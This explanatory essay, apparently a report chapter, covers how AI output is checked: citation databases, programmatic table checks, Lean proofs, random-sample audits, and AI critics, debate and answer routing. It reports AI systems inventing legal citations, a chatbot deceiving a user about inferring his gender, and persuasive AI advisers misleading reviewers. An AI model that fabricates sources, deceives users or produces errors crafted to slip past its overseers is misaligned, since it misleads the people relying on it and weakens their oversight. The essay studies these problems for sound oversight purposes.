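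Checking a legal citation depends little on what the reviewer knows but a good deal on what they can pay. In the United States, the official system for federal court records charges by the page, and a search in a commercial database can cost up to $100, so an American without a lawyer can't run the check that a law firm can. The remedy is better access, as in Canada, where CanLII is a free database of judgments from all the country's courts and is close to complete for cases since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

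A reviewer's memory is becoming a worse substitute for the database. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and collected more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 models typically cited landmark cases that other sources had cited over 500 times. For one version of GPT-4o, the typical figure was only 105, and few lawyers would expect to recognise a case that obscure. Newer models also put more citations into each document.

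The share of fake citations has not fallen steadily either. It was around 25 per cent in early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent in the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1. These figures count only citations that match no real case or carry the wrong name, so they leave out real cases that do not support the argument.

### Does the source say that?

To test support separately from access, Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave AI models the full text of each opinion. They used 85 decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The opinion supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half, and did not contain the information needed to settle the rest. The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified 97 per cent correctly. (Demir and Canbaz had also used that model to collect the real examples on which they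 patterned the claims, which may have helped it.)

The models were much better at detecting contradictions than missing support. On average they marked as supported 4.3 per cent of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4 per cent of the claims that the opinion did not address. People also find omissions harder to detect. A checker can point to the sentence that contradicts a claim, but has to search the whole document to establish that support is missing.

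Background knowledge made some of these errors more likely. One claim described an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the opinion gave only the number of the section of traffic law that the defendant had broken. Most of the models marked the claim as supported, apparently drawing on background knowledge of what that section covers. This was an error because the task was to check whether the opinion itself contained the description. A lawyer might well agree with the models, since the description is accurate.

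An expert reviewer could easily credit a source with something they learned elsewhere. A review procedure can guard against this by requiring the reviewer to copy out the sentence from the source that supports each claim, or to write "none found". A colleague who knows less about the subject can then compare the claim with the copied sentence. People can still disagree about whether the sentence supports the claim, but this limits the disagreement to two sentences and leaves a record of it.

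### Claims that a program can recalculate

A machine-learning paper reported that its method, APT, trained a model 8.4 times as fast as a rival method, but the training times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of about 8.66. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) found the discrepancy with a program called ARATest, and the APT paper's authors confirmed it.

Before ARATest can check a claim, someone has to write a *declaration* that states which figures the claim is about, how they should compare, and which cases count. In the study, an AI agent wrote the declarations. Fixed code then reads the figures from the table and returns one of three verdicts: the claim holds, the figures violate it, or the figures are not enough to decide it. The code uses no language model, so the same declaration and table always give the same verdict. It also reports the figures that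 caused each violation.

The declaration must state exactly what the claim covers. Another paper claimed that one measure predicted accuracy better than another on four named datasets. The claim explicitly excluded a fifth dataset in the paper's table, on which the result was reversed. A program that compared every row would have wrongly marked the claim as false.

He and colleagues also compared ARATest with AI judges. They took the results tables of two machine-learning papers and planted 553 faults, each of which made a true comparison false. Some faults swapped the figures for a new method and the one it was supposed to beat. Others moved a figure past the point where the comparison reversed, sometimes by a single unit in its last decimal place. ARATest detected all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 correct controls. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, working from the same claims and figures, detected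 342 (62 per cent), and 319 (58 per cent) when it could also use an exact calculator. The AI judges took nine to ten times as long per check as ARATest.

This comparison heavily favours ARATest. The researchers counted a change as a fault only if it made a declared comparison false, and the program evaluates declared comparisons, so anything less than a perfect score would have meant a bug. The scoring was also hard on the judges, which had to identify the comparison that the fault affected. In 265 of the 553 cases, the original table already broke another part of the claim, and a judge that pointed to this older problem scored a miss even though the violation was real.

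The result is still useful, because comparing figures is tedious and people do it badly. The volunteers who checked a paper on stem cells were doing much the same job by eye, and they found under 5 per cent of the discrepancies. If someone has written down exactly which figures should agree, there is little reason to leave the comparison to a person or a language model.

Most claims do not come in that form. He and colleagues studied 243 claims from 33 research projects, and the agent produced a faithful declaration tied to reported figures for only 54 (22 per cent). ARATest reached a definite verdict on 40, of which 32 held and 8 did not. If errors are equally common in all 243 claims, a program that catches every error in 22 per cent of the claims catches 22 per cent of all errors, far fewer than an AI judge that catches 60 per cent everywhere. Using the program where it applies and the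 judge elsewhere would catch 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.6, or about 69 per cent. That assumes the judge does as well on vaguer claims as on tables, which the study did not test.

Some errors came from preparing the check. Four of the eight violations were due to faults in the structured copies of the papers that ARATest reads, not in the papers themselves. In another case, the software that makes these copies had swapped two column headings. The declarations could be wrong too. In a trial with fewer types of comparison, the agent declared 24 claims, and an AI reviewer accepted only 18 of the declarations as faithful. Some rejected declarations had replaced a stated ratio with a simple "greater than", so a claim that a method was 8.4 times as fast would pass if the method were faster at all.

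Rerunning the code that produced the figures is a more demanding check, and it is often impossible. He and colleagues considered six research projects for this check but could use only two. The others did not reproduce a reported result closely enough, needed hardware the researchers did not have, ran for too long or lacked a licence. Even a successful rerun would repeat any mistake in the code.

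### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the strictest check of this kind. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and the software then verifies that each step follows logically from what came before. Anyone can run this check, even without understanding the mathematics. Writing a proof in Lean is now much easier because AI can write most of it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results.

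On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct the statement of a result.

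Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. All three withdrawals stem from one sign error. A complete Lean proof would almost certainly have exposed it, because Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, which does not follow from the step before it. The withdrawals are still weak evidence for Lean. About 55 per cent of the manuscripts had no code, so a single random mistake would have been slightly more likely than not to fall among them.

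OpenAI announced the withdrawals itself and attached an explanation of the flaw to each manuscript, but this does not establish who first noticed the wrong sign or why they were looking at that line. A specialist may have known that the result could not be right, in which case the catch depended on what the reviewer happened to know. Someone could equally have found the error by checking the proof step by step.

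### What the theorem says

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. For example, the Xena post defines Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although any attempt to prove it would fail.

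A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the code excluded zero but covered only exponents divisible by four. That statement is true because it follows from the exponent-four case, which Fermat himself proved in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still call the result "Fermat's Last Theorem". Somebody has to read the statement to see that it covers only some of the exponents.

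OpenAI's release contains similar mismatches. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13 per cent), the code does not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI described the code only as accompanying the papers, so the presence of Lean code does not show that a computer has checked the main theorem.

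A mathematician who knows Lean can often compare the formal statement with the paper quickly, but this is much harder when the statement relies on concepts that Lean's standard library does not yet define. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups on the list. It argues that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the statement false, and a false statement should have no proof.

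Someone also has to run the code, preferably someone who didn't produce it. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a much larger machine, on which the code compiled. The checking software can have faults as well. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported finding a bug in its core that could let a false proof through.

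Formal checking still needs a knowledgeable reader, but for a much smaller and more predictable task. To find a mistake in an ordinary proof, a referee might need to know any of hundreds of facts, and nobody can say beforehand which. With a Lean proof, the referee needs to understand only the statement and its definitions. An editor can use these to decide what expertise to look for, and can ask two people to write down separately what the statement means before they compare it with the paper.

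### How much can a random sample establish?

Few organisations can afford to have a person read every source and decide whether it supports the claim. They can do this for a random sample and estimate how common errors are in the rest. Suppose that a company has a large number of AI-written contract summaries, and an auditor compares 299 of them with the contracts and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all the summaries contained an error, the chance of such a clean sample would be

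0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5 per cent. With a higher error rate it would be smaller still. The auditor can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the summaries contain an error. For other sample sizes, a good approximation to the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of items checked, so 100 clean summaries support an error rate below about 3 per cent.

The size of the collection hardly matters if it is large. A sample of 299 supports the same upper limit on the error rate for 10,000 summaries as for a million, though a rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 100 faulty summaries in the smaller collection and almost 10,000 in the larger. If the auditor finds a single error in the 299, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. An auditor who wants to report a rate below 1 per cent even after finding one error has to plan for a sample of 473 from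 the start.

All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the summaries they check. If they catch only a share *c* of the errors, a sample of *n* summaries with an error rate *p* appears error-free with probability (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. The table shows how quickly missed errors weaken the result.

| Share of errors the auditor would find | Error rate that 299 clean items can rule out | Clean items needed to rule out 1% |
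|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

The journal reviewers who looked for planted errors found about 30 per cent of the major ones. An audit by similar reviewers could pass 299 papers in a row even if 3 per cent of papers overall had a major error. The bottom row covers checks of the wrong kind. For example, an auditor who confirms that all 299 contracts exist does not learn whether the summaries give the right dates. An organisation can estimate *c*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting known errors in some of the sample.

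The auditor must also choose the summaries at random. If they pick summaries that look suspicious, the result depends on what they know, and the calculation no longer applies. The calculation also fails if they open ten files and read thirty summaries in each, because errors may cluster in a few files that they never open.

Sampling suits the checks that take the most judgement. Software can easily look up every citation in a set of briefs, and lawyers can then read the sources for a random sample of 299. If they find several claims that the sources do not support, the rest of the briefs probably contain more, but someone still has to read the remaining sources to find them.

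## Can AI critics and debate replace knowledge the reviewer lacks?

Opening a source does little good if the reviewer can't understand it or doesn't know what to look for. Another AI system might supply the missing knowledge. Researchers have tested three ways to do this, each leaving the reviewer with a different task.

An AI *critic* reads the work and points out possible errors. In the Deloitte case, a critic might have pointed out that the publisher's catalogue did not list the book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford. A civil servant who knew nothing about welfare law could then have checked the catalogue. The critic takes over two steps of the simple model, knowing the fact and noticing the conflict, and leaves the reviewer to check the objection.

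In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. Each debater gains from exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them. If one debater says that a contract allows price rises and the other quotes a clause forbidding them, the judge only has to settle what that clause means. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

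In *routing*, people and the AI answer separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use for each item. Neither side learns anything from this, but if they know different things, a good rule would make use of what both know.

### Early critics and debates

In early experiments, critiques written by language models helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and computer code (McAleese et al., 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critics also complained about problems that did not exist, so someone had to check each complaint. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Upgrading both the writer and the critic may therefore not help reviewers.

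Debate was less successful at first. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, had more success when they hid the passage from the judge but let the debaters read it and quote from it. Judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser.

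Debate had a larger advantage when judges could not see the passage. A judge who has not read it can learn from almost any genuine quotation, and an opponent can quote lines that a lone adviser would rather leave out. Some of debate's advantage therefore came from giving judges evidence rather than helping them weigh it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges in 2024. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

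Fetching evidence may still be most of the help a reviewer needs. Australian officials apparently accepted Deloitte's report without opening the court orders it quoted, which put them in much the same position as a debate judge who can't see the passage. An opposing debater could have sent them to look for paragraph 25, which was missing.

### People who judged debates

Someone who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it already, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what people believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and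 the false one was that it dealt only with exploratory research. Someone who thought supersonic airliners had never flown would probably choose the false one. About half of the participants started with the right general belief about their subject and half with the wrong one.

Each participant chose a statement and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which fits 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. In another group, a single AI argued for one of the two statements, and accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments.

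The rise of 16 points is statistically significant, but it probably overstates what debate achieved. The debate group began below 50 per cent, so people who dropped their first answers and guessed would also have improved. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 68, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among other people in the study, who read a debate and then discussed it in a group, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent before the discussion began. That rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

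The comparison with a single adviser is even weaker. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The adviser also had to argue for a statement chosen in advance, which was false half the time, so a judge who believed everything the adviser wrote would have been right half the time. An ordinary assistant is meant to give the right answer, so a judge who believed it would usually be right more often. However, an earlier experiment showed how easily one AI arguing for a wrong answer can talk people out of a right one.

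People's confidence after a debate was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. When people judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. These high-confidence judgements made up just over a quarter of the total. An organisation could accept them and send the rest to a specialist, though one in four of the accepted judgements would still be wrong.

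Combining several people's votes helped more than letting them talk. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers people gave after reading a debate, giving more weight to confident people's votes. Group accuracy was 65.3 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent when they pooled people's earlier answers the same way. Discussion after the debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62 per cent. This fits the earlier advice that reviewers write down their objections before they meet.

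AI judges gained much less. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is too large a drop to be chance. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already and so had little to learn from the debates. The authors' explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

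### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic makes a difference. In their experiments, one AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI, which could see both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge also heard from the first AI alone. Neither adviser was assigned a position to defend, so the first AI was not at an artificial disadvantage when it advised alone.

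The researchers tried five combinations of stronger and weaker models and measured the judges' performance with an F1 score averaged over right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three combinations and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions, which judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often. They rejected right solutions about as often as before.

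The successful combinations differed from the failures in having a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In one of the failures, the judge was OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20B. Without a critic, it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the cases where it reached a correct verdict. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 per cent of them, and mostly summarised what the critic had written. The people at the flight simulator had likewise stopped watching the gauges that a computer monitored for them.

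Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful combination, so the study can't show which matters more. It covered only five combinations and had no human judges. But the conditions plausibly apply to people too. A lawyer who knows a field better than the AI critic gains little from its opinion, and one who accepts its objections without reading them ends up with the critic's errors instead of the author's.

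In the successful combinations, the critic's help brought the judge's score to within 3 points of the critic's own. The judge did hardly better than the critic, so errors the critic missed probably got through. The critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones.

When the researchers removed the rebuttals and left only the opening statements, judges in the successful combinations gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On tasks like these, an organisation can therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique, which takes less work to produce and less time to read.

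### Help that makes people agree with the AI

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people and AI judging the same material, is less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, drawn from eight sets related to AI safety. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message to its manager was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which director matched a chain of biographical clues. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of AI assistance, and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as the group's answer.

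Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 per cent. They were often right on different questions. Only the committees were right on 12.7 per cent, and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent. Some of the human successes needed only everyday knowledge. In one set of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have allowed.

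One form of assistance showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence in it. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help raters recognise when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. The next table scales their results to 1,000 questions.

| | Questions | Committee right without help | Committee right with Sonnet's suggestions |
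|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected only 20.6 per cent of Sonnet's errors, instead of 36.7 per cent. The 48 extra right answers in the first row are of little use to an organisation that already has Sonnet's answers. The 56 right answers lost in the second row are cases where people would have caught Sonnet's error.

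In the other form of assistance, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the person. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5 per cent, but committees corrected 21.8 per cent of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2 per cent. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reading its answers.

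These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort. Shi and colleagues also do not know who searched the web. Differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of the fall in corrections, because it is large and appears with both kinds of help, but its exact size is uncertain.

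One question shows how the help could mislead raters. A chatbot told a user which statistic matched "my demographic trend", an answer that made sense only if the user was a man. When asked about the user's gender, it said it had no such information. All three unassisted raters correctly judged this deceptive. Sonnet suggested both the right reading and the wrong one, but two of the three raters who saw its suggestions chose the wrong one. Across the deception questions where Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11 per cent of raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

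Assistance supplied missing knowledge on some questions. On 120 questions based on legislation and medical sources, which people answered poorly without help, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. On a set of factual questions, however, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points. The version of Sonnet that wrote them could not search the web, so people who might have looked up the answer themselves received guesses from memory.

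How an AI critic presents its help may matter as much as the knowledge behind it. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Rishub Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers relied on an AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A page from the contract lets reviewers check a claim themselves instead of simply accepting or rejecting the AI's conclusion. A critic for human reviewers should therefore show where a suspected fault is and which source would settle it, and perhaps withhold its opinion until the reviewer has looked.

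### Deciding whose answer to use

If people correct fewer errors once they have seen the AI's answer, an organisation could keep the two apart and choose between them afterwards. A perfect rule would pick the right answer whenever either source had it. With Sonnet and the unassisted committees, that would give 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent, well above either alone. For a real rule,

accuracy = P(AI right) + P(rule picks the people, only they are right) − P(rule picks the people, only the AI is right).

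Suppose a rule picks the people's answer on 60 per cent of the questions that only they got right, and also on 40 per cent of those that only Sonnet got right. Compared with always using Sonnet's answer, the rule gains 0.6 × 12.7 = 7.6 points and loses 0.4 × 15.5 = 6.2, a net improvement of 1.4. A rule only slightly better than a coin toss at telling these questions apart would lower accuracy, because there are more questions that only Sonnet got right.

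Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a question set, a measure of confidence, a way of adjusting it, and a pairing of people with an AI. Some of their rules selected the answer from whichever side was more confident. Others used the people's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a set level, or used both sides' confidence to predict who would be right. Even with the best rule for each configuration, picked after the results were known, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A few rules did help. For example, choosing the side that gave more consistent answers raised accuracy on the test questions from Sonnet's 67.0 per cent to 67.9, though a perfect rule would have reached 79.1.

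Sonnet's confidence was too weak a guide to whether its answers were right. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one only 73 per cent of the time. Confident errors are a particular problem. In 39 cases on the unsafe household tasks, people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so the rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer every time. Under such a rule, a confident mistake overrides the people who spotted it. If the organisation consults people only when the AI seems unsure, they never see the mistake at all.

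The 78 per cent target could also never have been fully reached. Someone who tossed a coin on every yes-or-no question would correct half of the AI's errors on those questions, but no rule could identify which half. Some of the 12.7 per cent must be lucky guesses like these. The unsafe household tasks are more promising, because people won those disagreements by 48 to 2. For such tasks, letting people decide every case would be simpler than building a rule to predict when to ask them.

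### Critics that share the author's mistakes

A critic can only supply knowledge that it has. If it learned from much the same text as the AI whose work it reviews, it may have the same gaps and misconceptions. Two reviewers have *correlated errors* when they tend to be wrong about the same items. Researchers measure this with a correlation, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. If each is wrong with probability *q*, then

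P(both wrong) = *q*² + φ*q*(1 − *q*).

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the human committees and the AI models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The table applies these correlations to two hypothetical reviewers who are each wrong 35 per cent of the time, close to the actual error rates.

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of one reviewer's errors that the other gets right |
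|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 12% | 65% |
| 0.41 (people and an AI) | 22% | 38% |
| 0.60 (Sonnet and Gemini) | 26% | 26% |
| 1 (identical) | 35% | 0% |

Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, so adding a competitor's model as a second reviewer only partly solves the problem. The human committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets. A less accurate reviewer can give a more useful second opinion if they make different mistakes. By contrast, eleven AI reviewers of psychology papers all missed the same seven planted omissions.

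*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much it helps to use a different model as the reviewer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each attempt and explained any objection, and Gemini had one chance to revise each rejected attempt. The reviewer was another copy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a model from a different family (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b), or a much weaker model that could solve almost none of the problems.

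| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| Different family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Much weaker model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The copy rejected more of Gemini's errors than the other reviewers did, but it also rejected a third of the correct solutions. Its sensitivity (*d*′ in signal detection theory) was about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for the reviewer from the other family. Gemini changed its answer after only 3 of the copy's 18 mistaken objections, each time from a correct answer to a wrong one. A person who didn't know the subject might have accepted more of the objections.

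The final scores of 58 and 64 are too close to show that the outside reviewer was better overall. With one model per condition, the comparison can't show whether it did well because it came from another family or because it was good at checking this kind of mathematics. The difference in false alarms is clearer, with one critic wrong in 1 of 28 objections and the other in 18 of 59. A reviewer who has to check every objection without knowing the subject would much prefer the critic with fewer false alarms, even if it found fewer errors.

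### Arguments that are hard to refute

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show what is wrong. A false argument may have dozens of steps that each look reasonable, and an opponent may be sure the conclusion is false without being able to point to the bad step. Breaking the argument up does not always help. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed a good deal about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026).

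Some evidence suggests that false views can win among AI judges. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave each copy a true or false general belief about the subject, and let them discuss a debate they had read. A copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, to 18.7 and 25.8 per cent respectively, although the difference between the two kinds of panel was clear only with seven judges. The false beliefs were part of the models' instructions, so some copies may have been following those instructions instead of judging the arguments.

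Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter kind of exchange, in which the reviewer judges a claim only by small checks they can carry out, not by how persuasively the AI argues. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies. The reviewer accepts the claim after a set number of passes and rejects it after one failure.

Suppose that each check exposes a false claim half the time, and that the reviewer makes a slip in 2 per cent of checks. If every slip favours the false claim, it survives five checks with a probability of about 0.51⁵, or 3 per cent. A true claim survives five checks if the reviewer makes no slips, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90 per cent. With ten checks, false claims almost never survive, but nearly a fifth of true ones fail. More checking is therefore not always better, particularly when the reviewer is tired and makes more slips.

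Checks that expose half of all false claims are hard to find. They exist for some mathematical claims, such as claims about the product of two large tables of numbers. For a conference schedule, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reviewer can pick a requirement at random and see whether the schedule meets it. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one, 20 random checks have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. A program that checks every entry would do better. The proposal is also untested on people, since the researchers used a second AI as the reviewer in their simulations.

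### Judgements without an agreed answer

All these experiments had an answer key, but many important judgements in research don't, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion or how far a laboratory result applies elsewhere. A critic can raise doubts about these judgements, but the reviewer can't settle whether the doubts are right by checking a document such as a catalogue or contract.

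In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) came close to testing such judgements by creating pairs of experimental designs in which the sounder one was known. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw, typically by changing about 2 per cent of the text. AI models then had to pick the sounder design. Over 1,858 pairs, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly 86 to 88 per cent of the time. They chose correctly in both orders of presentation on only 78 to 79 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

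The pairs are difficult because the researchers removed those that were easy for some models. A human check suggested that about 14 per cent of the pairs were not valid tests. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the score. Models tended to choose flawed designs that looked specific, open about their limits or conventional. One chose a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. The same features could easily sway human reviewers, so a critic with the same bias would confirm their mistake.

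*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse when someone has to combine many pieces of research into one conclusion. The paper is about AI systems that research the safety of their own successors. Debate divides a question into smaller ones, but some of those still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them too. Training also rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain may tend to be ones that human reviewers rarely notice.

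Even correct answers to the smaller questions can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find a new AI system safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors were unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that undermines every paper, the chance is at least 10 per cent. A judge could hear a debate about each paper and rule sensibly every time without learning that the papers share a theory. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing forms of debate have no good way to handle this, so for now someone has to know enough about all ten papers to notice what they have in common.
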